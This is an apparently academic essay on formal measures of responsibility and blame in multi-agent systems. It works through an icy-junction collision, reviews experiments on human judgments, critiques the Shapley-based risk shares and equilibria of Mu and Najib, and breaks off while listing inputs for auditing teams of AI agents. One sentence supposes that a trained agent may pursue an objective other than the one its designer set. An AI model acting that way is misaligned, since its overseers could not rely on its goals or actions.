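An investigator usually has only a record of events, which doesn't show how the environment would have responded to a different strategy. De Giacomo and colleagues hold the agent responsible if it would be responsible in at least one allowed environment that fits the record. This resolves doubt against the agent, contrary to Blackstone's principle.

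The model is less suitable for simultaneous choices because the environment responds to the agent's move. It allows an environment in which car 1 stops if car 2 keeps going but slides if car 2 brakes. Car 2 would do better to keep going in that environment, so it has an excuse for never braking. Car 2 loses this excuse if the specification guarantees that its brakes hold, because braking would then avoid a crash in every environment.

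### Whose beliefs should count

The main objection to all these definitions is that an artificial agent's beliefs and intentions are hard to establish. A planning program may store probabilities explicitly, but a neural network that maps camera images to braking commands need not contain a probability that car 1 will stop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge a similar problem for people, who don't have probabilities and utilities for everything that might happen.

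One reply is to use the beliefs a reasonable agent would have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend this for a drunk driver who thought he was safe to drive, and their formula works with any probabilities. For a machine, we can also ask what its designer could have known. Tests on ice would have shown that car 2's brakes hold only 40 percent of the time. If traffic records showed that other cars fail to stop at such junctions 30 percent of the time (an invented figure), car 2's blameworthiness would be $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$, regardless of what its software assumed.

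This makes the calculation possible, but a figure based on what the designer could have known may be a judgment of the designer more than of the car. People may also disagree about what was reasonable to believe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest considering sets of probabilities instead of a single estimate. For instance, if the chance that car 1 fails to stop could reasonably be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, car 2's blameworthiness lies between 0.08 and 0.2.

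When assigning blame, we can judge an agent by what it should have believed, for example about its brakes. Intention is harder to replace with such a standard, because what an agent should have wanted is not evidence of what it was trying to do. An investigator could use the objective that the designer gave the agent, but a trained system may have learned to pursue a different one.

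## One collision judged by each definition

Suppose neither car brakes at the icy junction, and they crash. Assume that both cars know how often brakes hold on this road but not whether they will hold this time, and that a crash carries a penalty of 1 and braking carries none. Mu and Najib calculate the shares of avoidable risk, and the other results come from applying each definition to the same probabilities.

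| Definition | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and strategic backward responsibility | 0 | 0 |
| Blamability (knew an action that would have prevented it) | no | no |
| Active responsibility | no | no |
| Passive responsibility | yes | yes |
| Contributive responsibility (the NESS test) | yes | yes |
| Passive degree, if each car usually brakes half the time | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Causal backward responsibility, grip settled before the cars choose | 0, 1/2 or 1 | 0, 1/2 or 1 |
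| Causal backward responsibility, grip settled only after braking | 0 | 0 |
| Share of avoidable risk | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Lost performance: marginal contribution | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Lost performance: max-efficient rationality | 0.48 to 0.8 | 0.08 to 0.4 |
| Lost performance: average participation | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Individual blameworthiness, with correct beliefs | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share of the pair's blameworthiness | 0.64 | 0.24 |

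Neither car is responsible under forward or strategic responsibility, because both definitions require that the crash could have been avoided with certainty, and even two braking cars crash with probability 0.12. The cars are also not blamable, since neither knew of an action that was sure to prevent the crash.

Neither car is actively responsible, because the other might have braked and stopped. Passive responsibility depends on how the test handles chance. Parker and colleagues wrote their test for games without chance, where another plan either avoids the outcome or doesn't. Mu and colleagues extend it to games with chance by asking whether at least one possible play avoids the outcome while the others act as they did. Under this extension, both cars are passively responsible because either could have braked and stopped. Neither would be if the test required a plan that was certain to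 avoid the collision.

The passive degree can't be calculated for cars that never brake, because no play then avoids a crash and the formula divides zero by zero. If each car instead brakes half the time, the probability of avoiding a crash is 0.52. The probability that car 1 stops while car 2 keeps going is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.2$, so car 1's degree is $0.2/0.52$, or 0.38. For car 2, the same calculation gives $0.1/0.52$, or 0.19.

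Most of the other numbers come from how much braking would have lowered the crash probability: 0.8 if only car 1 had braked, 0.4 if only car 2 had, and 0.88 if both had. The separate effects add up to 1.2, which is 0.32 more than the effect of both braking, because the sum counts twice the cases in which either car could have prevented the crash by itself.

The definitions differ mainly in how they assign this overlap. Marginal contribution and individual blameworthiness count it in full for each car. The Shapley value splits it equally, which gives car 1 $0.8 - 0.16 = 0.64$ and car 2 $0.4 - 0.16 = 0.24$. Max-efficient rationality fixes the total at 0.88 but allows any division of the overlap, so it gives each car a range of values. Average participation gives car 1 $(0.8 + 0.44)/3$ and car 2 $(0.4 + 0.44)/3$, and leaves part of the 0.88 unassigned.

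### Where the model puts the skid

Causal backward responsibility has two rows in the table because its result depends on whether the road's grip was one of the chance moves that Baier and colleagues hold fixed.

Suppose first that Nature decides how well each car's tyres will grip before the cars choose. We can then say what would have happened if either car had braked:

| Whose brakes would have held | Probability | Car 1's share | Car 2's share |
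|---|---|---|---|
| both cars' | $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| only car 1's | $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ | 1 | 0 |
| only car 2's | $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$ | 0 | 1 |
| neither car's | $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ | 0 | 0 |

Car 1's average share is $0.16 + 0.48 = 0.64$, and car 2's is $0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24$. These equal the shares of avoidable risk. The 0.12 that Mu and Najib assign to no agent is the probability of the last row, where the causal definition produces a void.

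The shares match because the Shapley value is additive. For any given grip, a coalition has the value 1 if it could have avoided the crash by braking, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all possible grips, its value is the amount by which its braking lowers the crash probability. Additivity means that averaging the shares gives the same result as calculating shares from the average values.

The averages even survive a different account of how luck works. Suppose Nature draws one number between 0 and 1 for the whole junction, and the cars crash if it is below the crash probability for whatever they do. If neither brakes, the results are:

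- below 0.12, nothing would have helped, so nobody is responsible;
- from 0.12 to 0.2, only braking by both cars would have helped, so each has a share of 1/2;
- from 0.2 to 0.6, car 1 could have prevented the crash alone but car 2 could not, so car 1 has a share of 1;
- above 0.6, either could have prevented it alone, so each again has 1/2.

The averages are still 0.64 and 0.24, but car 2 now never bears all the responsibility. How luck works therefore affects the division of responsibility for a single crash, but not the averages, provided that braking never turns a safe passage into a crash.

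In other games, the average causal shares and the shares of avoidable risk can differ. When Bob draws the short straw without knowing which is which, he could have avoided losing by taking the other one. With the straws held fixed, his causal share is therefore 1 whenever he loses, or 1/2 on average. His share of avoidable risk is 0, because either choice gave him the same chance of losing. Knowing which straw was short would have changed Bob's best choice, whereas at the junction braking was best for both cars whatever the grip.

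If Nature instead decides only after a car brakes whether it will slide, there is no result to hold fixed, and the outcome is a void, as it was when only car 2 braked.

The order also matters in *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution* (Engl, 2022), which adapts Chockler and Halpern's $1/(k+1)$ so that a different chance move can count as one of the $k$ changes, but only from the agent's first decision onwards. Suppose neither car's brakes would have held. If Nature settled this before the cars chose, neither car is responsible for the crash after the fact. If Nature settled it at the same moment as their choices, each car gets 1/2, because one change of luck would have made either car decisive.

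Sometimes the facts suggest which model to use. The live bullet was already in one marksman's rifle when the squad fired, so it makes sense to put the chance move that placed it there first. Ice that was already on the road is similar, and an investigator might be able to test it. But if a skid depends on exactly how and when the car brakes, there may be no fact about what would have happened.

### The crash or the policy

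If neither car braked this time but each usually braked half the time, the risk shares would fall to 0.28 and 0.08. Passive responsibility and the causal shares for each possible grip would stay the same, because they concern what happened this time.

People seem to care about both. In a laboratory in Cologne, Engl asked participants to judge invented situations in which two people, A and B, brought about an event. Participants rated A as "not at all", "little", "medium" or "very" responsible, and earned an extra €6 if one of their answers, chosen at random, matched the most common answer in their session. This encouraged them to report what they thought others would say, not necessarily their own view.

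In one situation, the event happened only if A and B chose the same option, and both chose option 1. Of 60 participants, 88 percent called A "very" responsible when B had been 90 percent likely to choose option 1, compared with 27 percent when B had been 10 percent likely to choose it.

In both versions, A could have prevented the event by switching, so passive responsibility can't explain the difference. Mu and Najib's measure does predict the direction of the difference. When B was 90 percent likely to choose option 1, A's share is 0.4, because switching would have lowered the probability of a match from 0.9 to 0.1 if B kept to its strategy, but would have made no difference if B did its best. When B was only 10 percent likely to choose option 1, A had already picked the safer option and has a share of 0. Yet only 12 percent of participants said that A was not at all responsible, and most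 held A partly responsible even though its choice was sensible.

This fits the findings of *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013), which models human judgments using two factors. An agent's pivotality is whether it made a difference to what happened, and its criticality is how important it seemed before anyone acted. People apparently mix these factors, which the backward and forward definitions separate.

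### What the other car would have done

The choice of counterfactual baseline changes both the size of the cars' shares and the ratio between them. If we hold the other car's behaviour fixed, car 1 adds twice as much risk as car 2. If we instead assume the other car would have braked, car 1 adds six times as much (0.48 against 0.08), because car 1's good brakes would have removed most of the danger car 2 created.

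In a dispute over compensation, car 1 would pay about 67 percent if we held the other car fixed, 86 percent if we assumed that it braked, and 73 percent under the Shapley value, which averages the two baselines. (All three figures assume that the cars must cover the whole sum between them.)

Experiments suggest that people consider who could have replaced an agent, rather than simply holding everyone else fixed. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) describe a village where building a ship takes a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. One of each helps, and the ship gets built. All three were necessary, so the but-for test treats them alike if nobody else would have stepped in. But participants assigned less responsibility to a helper with many available substitutes than to one with few, and their judgments also depended on how likely a substitute was to be available.

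The three experiments covered only good outcomes. Wu and Gerstenberg's *Corrigendum to ‘If not me, then who?’* corrects the paper's statement that participants were randomly assigned to judge either people or physical objects. In fact, the first 50 in each experiment judged people and the next 50 judged objects. This weakens comparisons between the two groups more than it weakens the evidence for an effect of replaceability, which varied from trial to trial.

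Engl found a similar effect in a case where A brought about an event immediately, so B never had to choose. If A had chosen differently, B would have decided whether the event happened. When B would have prevented it with probability 0.9, 87 percent of 39 participants called A "very" responsible, compared with 41 percent when that probability was 0.1.

This partly supports Baier and colleagues' treatment of the accident bystanders, where one person's share of responsibility depended on whether another would have followed their example. Engl's participants cared about such hypothetical reactions, but Engl told them the probabilities, which an investigator would have to estimate. *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) reports three experiments in which people also held those who could influence others more responsible. They assigned more responsibility to influencers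 who knew about their potential impact than to those who didn't.

In *When contributions make a difference*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) found that the last player in a sequential team challenge got less blame or credit if the result was already settled. Neither car at the junction moves last, so the order of moves can't determine which car is more responsible for the 0.32 that either could have prevented.

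### Whether responsibility has to add up

Marginal contribution counts the overlap toward both cars' responsibility, which some might call double counting. But if two people could each have prevented a death, it is not obvious that the presence of one makes the other less responsible.

Engl tested this with two situations in which A and B both chose option 1. The event required both choices in the first situation, but either one was enough in the second. In both situations, A and B each have a causal share of 1/2 under Baier and colleagues' definition and a risk share of 1/2 under Mu and Najib's. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1 for each agent in the first situation and 1/2 in the second.

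The results supported Chockler and Halpern's definition. Of 99 participants, 58 percent called A "very" responsible when A's choice was necessary, compared with 35 percent when it wasn't. Only 6 percent said A was not at all responsible in the second situation, although A alone could not have prevented the event. Neither dividing responsibility equally nor the but-for test predicts this pattern.

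An older experiment also supports Chockler and Halpern's approach. In *Spreading the blame* (2010), Gerstenberg and Lagnado had each participant count triangles in complicated diagrams as part of a team with three computer players. Three groups played under different rules for combining individual answers into a team result. Participants' judgments of responsibility changed with the rule, and Chockler and Halpern's model predicted them best of the models tested.

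Three experiments in *Finding fault* show why counting changes along a single path may still be too simple. When a team needed both of two players to succeed, people blamed one player more if the other had succeeded. When either player's success was enough for their part of the task, people blamed a player less if more of that player's substitutes had succeeded. The results suggest that people consider several ways an agent could have become decisive.

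But people don't always take teammates into account. In the darts experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues, a player who hit the centre got an average credit of 8.77 out of 10 if the teammate missed and 8.75 if the teammate also hit. Chockler and Halpern's formula would have halved the credit in the second case, because one hit was enough to win.

Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that the instructions explain this. They had told participants that each rating would affect that player's own payoff, whereas the triangle game rewarded the team as a whole. If this is right, whether people divide responsibility depends partly on what they think the rating is for. It would then be unwise to use the same measure to split a bill and to assess individual conduct.

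Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, asked 90 people in the UK about a man who instructs another to attack a woman, who dies. Each participant rated both men freely and then gave ratings that had to add up to 100. The researchers rescaled the free ratings to proportions and averaged them with the second set. The attacker got 54.2 percent of the blame and the instigator 45.8 percent. Rescaling makes the two kinds of rating comparable, but it removes how far the free ratings' total was above or below 100.

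### Certain avoidance, skill and bad luck

Requiring certain avoidance clears both cars. Under the threshold definition of Gladyshev and colleagues, the answer depends on the acceptable risk:

| Acceptable risk | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| at least 0.6, but below 1 | each car individually |
| at least 0.2, but below 0.6 | car 1 alone |
| at least 0.12, but below 0.2 | the two cars jointly |
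| below 0.12 | nobody |

Car 2 bears no responsibility for exceeding a limit of 0.5, because its brakes were too poor for it to meet that limit alone, but it is still assigned a share of the avoidable risk. Both approaches assign more responsibility to better-equipped agents, and the darts experiment is the closest test of whether people agree.

When a skilled and an unskilled player both missed by a small distance, 26 of the 52 participants blamed the skilled player more, 9 blamed the unskilled player more, and 17 blamed them equally. When both missed by a larger distance, the numbers were 22, 12 and 18. Blaming the skilled player more was the most common response in both cases, but no more than half of the participants gave it.

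Skill also had a small effect: over all the losing teams, skilled players' average blame was only about an eighth higher. If we treated a miss like a failure to brake, the players' success rates in practice (75 and 30 percent) would give risk shares of 0.64 and 0.19, a ratio of more than three to one. The dart's distance from the centre mattered more than skill, even though only a hit counted. Players whose darts landed in the outer ring got an average of 6.53 points of blame out of 10, compared with 5.55 for the middle ring.

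Mu and Najib's measure assigns no share of responsibility to a player who aims and misses, so these numbers seem to be evidence against holding nobody responsible for unavoidable risk. But participants may not have seen the misses as bad luck. At the end of the experiment, they tended to explain poor throws by low effort, pressure and a lack of intention to make the shot. The experiment therefore can't separate blame for bad luck from blame for not trying hard enough.

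A box-lifting task separates them better because it states how hard each person tried. Two contestants try to lift a box, each with a force equal to their strength multiplied by their effort. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues compared seven models of how people assign credit and blame in this task. The best model combined the effort contestants made with the additional effort they could have made. This supports distinguishing a car that brakes and slides from one that never brakes, though the task had no element of chance like the skid.

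Ten language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were also tested on the same cases. Most of their answers fitted a simpler rule based on force alone, and differed from human judgments mainly when the lift failed. Larger models' answers were closer to human judgments, but all ten models are old, so the results may not apply to current systems.

### How much ordinary judgments can decide

Ordinary judgments matter when courts rely on them. Cheung and colleagues cite a British case, *Stapley v. Gypsum Mines*, in which the court held that causation should be decided as a reasonable, properly instructed jury would, without using a scientific or logical theory. If a definition is meant to predict what juries will say, experiments can show that it fails.

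Experiments on people's judgments can't show that juries are right. In the study by Cheung and colleagues, participants also called the attacker more of a cause than the instigator, by 58.4 to 41.6 percent. Yet Anglo-American criminal law generally treats someone who orders a killing as at least as culpable as the person who carries it out. In further experiments, intentions affected judgments more than closeness to the harm did, and participants blamed the attacker less when the instigator's intention was stronger. None of the causal or risk-based measures applied to the junction includes intention, so a mismatch with ordinary blame need not count against them as measures of causal contribution.

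An investigator could not learn from a survey whether car 1's brakes would have held at the junction, even if most respondents preferred to hold the grip fixed when judging what car 1 could have done.

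## Whether the shares are fair and give agents good incentives

If people use shares of responsibility to divide a bill or penalise agents, the shares should match ordinary judgments, but the division should also be fair and the penalties should not make agents behave worse. Mu and Najib claim that their shares of avoidable risk are fair and consistent, and they also study agents that are penalised for their shares. Their fairness claims hold, but their consistency claims don't, and the penalties can reward an agent for making harm more likely.

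### Two routes to the same shares

Mu and Najib calculate shares from $v(A)$, the lowest risk the other agents could have achieved while the members of $A$ kept their strategies. Triantafyllou and colleagues calculate them from $\Delta_S$, the improvement that the members of $S$ could have made while everyone else behaved as before. The two Shapley values are equal if the reward is $-1$ for the bad outcome and 0 otherwise, with no discounting.

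With this reward, the expected return is minus the probability of the outcome $\varphi$. The most that $S$ could have gained is therefore the largest reduction it could have made in that probability:

$$\Delta_S = P(\varphi\mid\sigma) - \min_{\sigma'_S}P(\varphi\mid\sigma'_S,\sigma_{-S}) = v(N) - v(N\setminus S).$$

Game theorists call this function of $S$ the dual of $v$. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) explains that if $v$ records which coalitions can pass a proposal, its dual records which can block one. The Shapley value gives each voter the same power in both games, a property called self-duality.

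To see why, suppose agent $i$ joins after the agents in $J$. Its contribution to the dual is

$$\Delta_{J\cup\{i\}}-\Delta_J = v(N\setminus J)-v(N\setminus(J\cup\{i\})),$$

which is exactly what $i$ would contribute to $v$ if the agents joined in the reverse order. Every order has one reverse, and the Shapley value gives all orders equal weight, so the averages are equal.

At the icy junction, when neither car brakes, $\Delta$ is 0.8 for car 1, 0.4 for car 2 and 0.88 for both:

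| Order of joining | Car 1 adds to $v$ | Car 2 adds to $v$ | Car 1 adds to the dual | Car 2 adds to the dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car 1 first | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| car 2 first | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| average | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

This property depends on the equal weights. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022), which applies cooperative games to a statistical problem, notes that other rules based on orders of joining need not have it. For example, if we always counted car 1 first, its share would be 0.48 under $v$ and 0.8 under the dual. The Shapley value averages the two. This is convenient, but it doesn't show that the average is the right share.

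Because the shares are equal, results about one proposal carry over to the other. The properties that single out the Shapley value for dividing $\Delta$ therefore support Mu and Najib's choice, but their shares must also lack performance monotonicity. (If the outcome has a deadline, the states need to include a clock for the reward to depend on time, and agents can then count steps, which Mu and Najib don't allow.)

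### Splitting or widening the outcome

The properties that Mu and Najib call fairness are efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property. The Shapley value has these whatever $v$ measures, so they hold here. For consistency, they claim three more:

- Sub-additivity: an agent's share for "X or Y" is at most its share for X plus its share for Y.
- Exact additivity: the two sides are equal if X and Y can't both happen and the agents could have avoided both.
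- Monotonicity: if X implies Z, and Z is avoidable, an agent's share for Z is at least its share for X.

A one-round game refutes all three. A factory either dumps waste into a river or stores it. At the same time, a sluice keeper directs the river into the left lake or the right lake. X is the event that fish die in the left lake, and Y that fish die in the right lake. The factory dumps its waste, and the keeper chooses the left lake.

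| | X | Y | X or Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ if both keep to what they did | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $v$ if only the factory does | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $v$ if only the keeper does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $v$ if neither does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factory's share | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeper's share | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The factory's share for "X or Y" is 1, but its shares for X and Y add up to 1/2. This violates both kinds of additivity, since the waste can't reach both lakes and the factory could have stored it. The keeper's share falls from 1/2 to 0 when we widen the outcome from X to "X or Y", which violates monotonicity.

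The shares seem right. The keeper could have saved the left lake only by sacrificing the right one, so fish would have died somewhere whatever he did. The practical problem is that his responsibility depends on how the complaint is worded. He is half responsible if the complaint is about the left lake, but not responsible if it is about dead fish in general.

The proofs contain two mistakes. One is in the proof of sub-additivity, where Mu and Najib assume that the minimum of a sum is at most the sum of the minima. It is actually at least that sum, because a single response has to deal with both outcomes. For example, once the waste is in the river, the keeper can spare either lake, so each minimum is 0, but he can't spare both, so the minimum for "X or Y" is 1.

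All three proofs also assume that if $v$ does not fall for any coalition, no agent's share falls. In the table, $v$ for "X or Y" is never lower than $v$ for X, yet the keeper's share falls. An agent's Shapley value depends only on its marginal contributions, as Miklós Pintér notes in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008). Widening the outcome raised $v$ for the factory alone to 1, so the keeper no longer adds anything.

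The junction examples in the paper don't reveal the problem. In one, the outcome is "crash or safe passage", which is certain, and all shares are 0. The paper prints 0.12 for $v$ instead of 1, but the shares are the same either way. Another example compares a crash in one step with a crash within two steps, which are equally likely.

Voting theory does have a valid rule for "or", the transfer axiom, which Abe discusses. We can combine two voting games into one game where a coalition wins if it wins either original, and another where it wins only if it wins both. Each voter's total power is the same in the two combined games as in the original two. The rule doesn't help with the lakes because the factory's action guarantees "X or Y" without guaranteeing either one.

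Shares for separate outcomes do add up if, for every coalition, the same response by the other agents minimises the risk of both outcomes. Suppose that 30 percent of crashes at the junction injure someone, regardless of how the cars behave. Braking then reduces both kinds of crash. When neither car brakes, car 1's share is 0.192 for a crash with injuries and 0.448 for one without, which add up to its share of 0.64 for a crash of either kind.

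### When doing better raises an agent's share

Suppose we use the shares as penalties. A delivery robot has to take medicine to a hospital ward. It can take a long detour or go to a locked door, which a second robot can open from the other side. The second robot chooses at the same moment whether to go to the door or carry on with its own work. If both go to the door, the medicine arrives on time. If only the delivery robot does, the medicine is always late. If the delivery robot takes the detour, the medicine is late 90 percent of the time, whatever the second robot does.

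If the second robot carries on with its own work, the delivery robot should take the detour, because that reduces the risk from 1 to 0.9. But taking the detour raises the delivery robot's share of responsibility from 0.05 to 0.45.

The reason is that $v(J)$ already assumes that every agent outside $J$ does its best. An agent's actual strategy therefore affects its share only through coalitions that include it. With two agents, agent 1's share is

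$$\tfrac12 v(\{1,2\}) + \tfrac12 v(\{1\}) - \text{a term that agent 1 cannot affect}.$$

The first $v$ is the actual risk, and the second is the risk if agent 2 had done its best. The detour lowers the actual risk by 0.1, but it raises the hypothetical risk from 0 to 0.9, because the second robot could have opened the door. The net effect on the share is $(-0.1+0.9)/2 = 0.4$.

With $n$ agents, the actual risk has a weight of only $1/n$, so in a team of ten, nine-tenths of the weight falls on situations in which some of the others behaved better than they did. This matters when the best action depends on whether the others cooperate, but not at the junction, where braking reduces the risk whatever the other car does.

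The impossibility proof by Triantafyllou and colleagues shows that replacing the Shapley value with another fair rule would not solve the problem. The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. If we convert the rewards into probabilities, harm is certain when both choose 0, and impossible when both choose 2 or when one chooses 0 and the other 2. In every other case, the probability of harm is 0.55.

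Suppose agent 2 chooses 0. If agent 1 also chooses 0, either agent could have removed the whole risk by choosing 2 instead. Their positions are identical, so efficiency and symmetry require a blame of 0.5 each. If agent 1 chooses 1, the risk falls to 0.55 and agent 2 can't change it. Agent 2 then adds nothing to any group, so it must get 0 and agent 1 gets the whole 0.55. Agent 1 therefore gets more blame for choosing 1 than for choosing 0, even though choosing 1 makes harm less likely.

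### What the remedies cost

We could keep performance monotonicity by giving up efficiency. The table below compares the Shapley value with marginal contribution, which has performance monotonicity, and average participation, which has a weaker form of it. Each pair gives the delivery robot's blame, then the second robot's.

| Delivery robot | Second robot | Risk of lateness | Shapley value | Marginal contribution | Average participation |
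|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes to door | does own work | 1 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.1, 1 | 0.2, 0.5 |
| goes to door | goes to door | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| takes detour | does own work | 0.9 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0, 0 | 0.15, 0.15 |
| takes detour | goes to door | 0.9 | 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 0 | 0.6, 0 |

Both alternatives now reward the delivery robot for taking the detour when the second robot does its own work. But marginal contribution then assigns none of the 90 percent risk that the robots could have removed together, and average participation assigns only a third of it.

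An agent that receives little blame can still have a strong incentive to reduce risk, despite the concern of Triantafyllou and colleagues about under-blaming, because its incentive depends on how much its blame changes when its behaviour does. Under marginal contribution, an agent's blame falls by the full amount of any reduction in risk that it achieves. Fining every agent whenever harm occurs would give the same incentives, but agents would then also pay for harm they could not have prevented.

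Under average participation, a reduction in risk lowers an agent's blame by less. If all $n$ agents are pivotal before and after the change, an agent's blame falls by $1/n$ of the reduction. In the table, the detour lowers the risk by 0.1 and the delivery robot's blame by 0.05. A designer could correct for this by multiplying the penalty by $n$.

A more serious problem with marginal contribution is that it can leave agents stuck. Suppose the two robots care only about reducing their own blame. If one takes the detour and the other does its own work, neither gets any blame, so neither has a reason to change. Under the Shapley value, each robot gets less blame if it goes to the door, whatever the other does, so both go and the medicine arrives on time. The Shapley value penalises the sensible detour because it penalises giving up on a partner, which can be useful if the partner can respond.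 But if the second robot has broken down and is wrongly modelled as still able to come, the penalty only keeps the delivery robot waiting at a locked door.

Average participation avoids both problems in this game, though it can also penalise an agent for improving when the improvement stops another agent from being pivotal. Uncertainty about policies is a further difficulty. The cautious version of marginal contribution that Triantafyllou and colleagues tested assigned no blame even for small errors, and an agent whose blame stays at zero whatever it does has no incentive to improve.

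### Agents that pay for their shares

Mu and Najib give each agent a utility equal to its expected reward minus $\lambda$ times its share of responsibility, where $\lambda$ is how much reward the agent would give up to avoid one unit of responsibility. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile in which no agent can raise its utility by changing only its own strategy.

In their junction example, car 1 earns 3 for braking and 2 for keeping going, while car 2 earns 1 for braking and 3 for keeping going. A crash lowers car 1's reward by 3 and car 2's by 1. For $\lambda=10$, they report an equilibrium in which car 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625. The cars would then crash about half the time.

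Ordinary expected rewards give a different result. If the cars brake with probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$, their utilities are

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= 2+x_1-3(1-0.8x_1)(1-0.4x_2)-\lambda(1-x_1)(0.64-0.16x_2),\\
u_2 &= 3-2x_2-(1-0.8x_1)(1-0.4x_2)-\lambda(1-x_2)(0.24-0.16x_1).
\end{aligned}$$

Car 1 always brakes, because braking earns it more, makes a crash less likely and reduces its share. With $x_1=1$, the slope of $u_2$ in $x_2$ is

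$$-2+0.08+0.08\lambda,$$

which is positive only if $\lambda$ exceeds 24. For $\lambda=10$, car 2 therefore never brakes, and the crash probability is 0.2.

The published figures differ partly because Mu and Najib count rewards only on plays that end in a crash, so a safe passage earns nothing and car 2 gains by driving on and crashing. Even by that method, the coefficient of $x_1x_2$ in car 1's reward should be $-0.4$ instead of $-1.6$, and with this correction car 1 would always brake. The values of $v$ also contradict the paper's earlier example. These values give both cars a share of 0 when neither brakes, and give car 2 a share of $-0.12$ when both brake, although shares can't be negative.

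The corrected calculation also shows that one agent's caution can weaken another's incentive to be cautious. If car 1 never braked, a $\lambda$ of about 6.7 would be enough to make car 2 brake. When car 1 always brakes, car 2's share for keeping going is 0.08 instead of 0.24, and $\lambda$ has to exceed 24.

This isn't necessarily a fault. When car 1 brakes, braking reduces car 2's reward by two units and the crash probability by 0.08, so it is worthwhile only if a crash does more than 25 units of total damage. Car 2 bears one unit of that damage itself, so setting $\lambda$ equal to the damage to others would lead it to the right decision. But if car 1 never braked, braking by car 2 would lower the crash probability by 0.4 and car 2's share by only 0.24, so the same $\lambda$ would give car 2 too little incentive to brake.

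In their earlier paper, Mu and colleagues weighed reward against a combination of the active and passive degrees. They suggest that different weightings could represent different norms, with penalties for breaking them. They calculate two equilibria for the game in which two agents try to catch a ball. The first ignores responsibility and the second considers only responsibility, so neither shows agents trading reward against responsibility. In the second, agent 1 always catches and agent 2 always skips. The bad outcome, a collision or a dropped ball, then never occurs, and the formula for the active degree divides zero by zero.

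### Why there may be no equilibrium

John Nash proved that every finite game with ordinary expected payoffs has an equilibrium, though the players may have to choose at random. The theorem relies on the fact that any mixture of two actions that are equally good for a player is equally good too. This holds because the player's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of its actions.

The penalised utility need not be linear when the outcome is about reaching or avoiding certain states, though Mu and Najib claim that it is linear in this case too. They argue that agents can do their best in such games without choosing at random, which is true of best responses but doesn't make $v$ linear. In a one-round game, the risk is linear in an agent's own probabilities for any fixed response by the others. But $v$ is the minimum of this risk over all responses, and a minimum of linear functions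 is concave, meaning that its graph can bend downwards but not upwards. The agent's share is therefore concave too. Subtracting it makes the utility convex, so a mixture of two equally good actions can be worse than either.

A version of heads or tails shows the consequence. Player 1 earns 1 if the two choices match, and player 2 earns 1 if they don't. Both are penalized for a mismatch. Without penalties, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability, which gives each a share of 1/4.

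Suppose player 1 now switches to always choosing heads. Its expected reward is still 1/2, but its share falls to 0, because player 2 could then have been sure of matching it. Player 2 has the same reason to stop choosing at random. Whatever the other player does, one of the two definite choices is better than any mixture. But no pair of definite choices is stable either. If the choices match, player 2 wants to switch, since a mismatch earns it 1 and it loses only $\lambda/2$, which is less than 1 when $\lambda$ is below 2. If they don't match, player 1 wants to switch. So for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 2, however small, the game has no equilibrium.

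Mu and Najib's method would report an equilibrium anyway. It solves equations that require all the actions in an agent's mixture to be equally good, and choosing heads half the time satisfies them. Yet each player could gain $\lambda/4$ by choosing one action with certainty. If $\lambda$ is tiny, so is that gain, and the result is at least close to an equilibrium.

Similar problems arise in other games where utility isn't linear. Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2021), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs*, study players who care about several kinds of payoff and apply a utility function to the averages. They prove that an equilibrium exists if these functions are continuous and quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture is never worse than its worst part. An equilibrium isn't guaranteed if the functions are strictly convex.

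Convexity simplifies the search for equilibria in which no player randomises. A player with a convex utility always has a best response that is a single action, so we can list the utilities for every combination of single actions and check whether any player would gain by switching. Ropke and colleagues base an algorithm on this idea. In the penalised game of heads or tails, none of the four combinations is an equilibrium.

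Deciding whether an equilibrium exists may be hard in larger games. *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* (Mavronicolas, 2015) considers players who minimise their expected cost plus a measure of risk, such as the variance. Deciding whether these games have an equilibrium is strongly NP-hard, even in a simple class of scheduling games with two strategies. The result doesn't cover responsibility penalties, but they change the utilities in a similar way.

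A penalty based on marginal contribution would restore the guarantee that a Nash equilibrium exists in one-round games. It differs from a penalty on the actual risk only by an amount the agent can't affect, so each agent's utility is linear in its own probabilities and Nash's theorem applies. In longer games, a memoryless agent may return to the same state and use the same probabilities again. These probabilities are then multiplied together, so the agent's utility need not be linear or convex. Even when equilibria exist, there may be none with the property a designer wants. Mu and colleagues leave this problem open, but suggest changing the rewards or introducing explicit norms.

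## Using the definitions to audit AI agents

The icy junction came with a list of players, a table of probabilities and one obvious harm. Teams of AI agents come with none of these, so an auditor has to construct the game before applying a definition to it. That takes five inputs:

- a stated outcome, such as "the agents delete records of active customers";
- boundaries that settle which components count as separate agents;
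- a log of what each agent did and what information it had at the time;
- a model of the environment, including how likely each result was;
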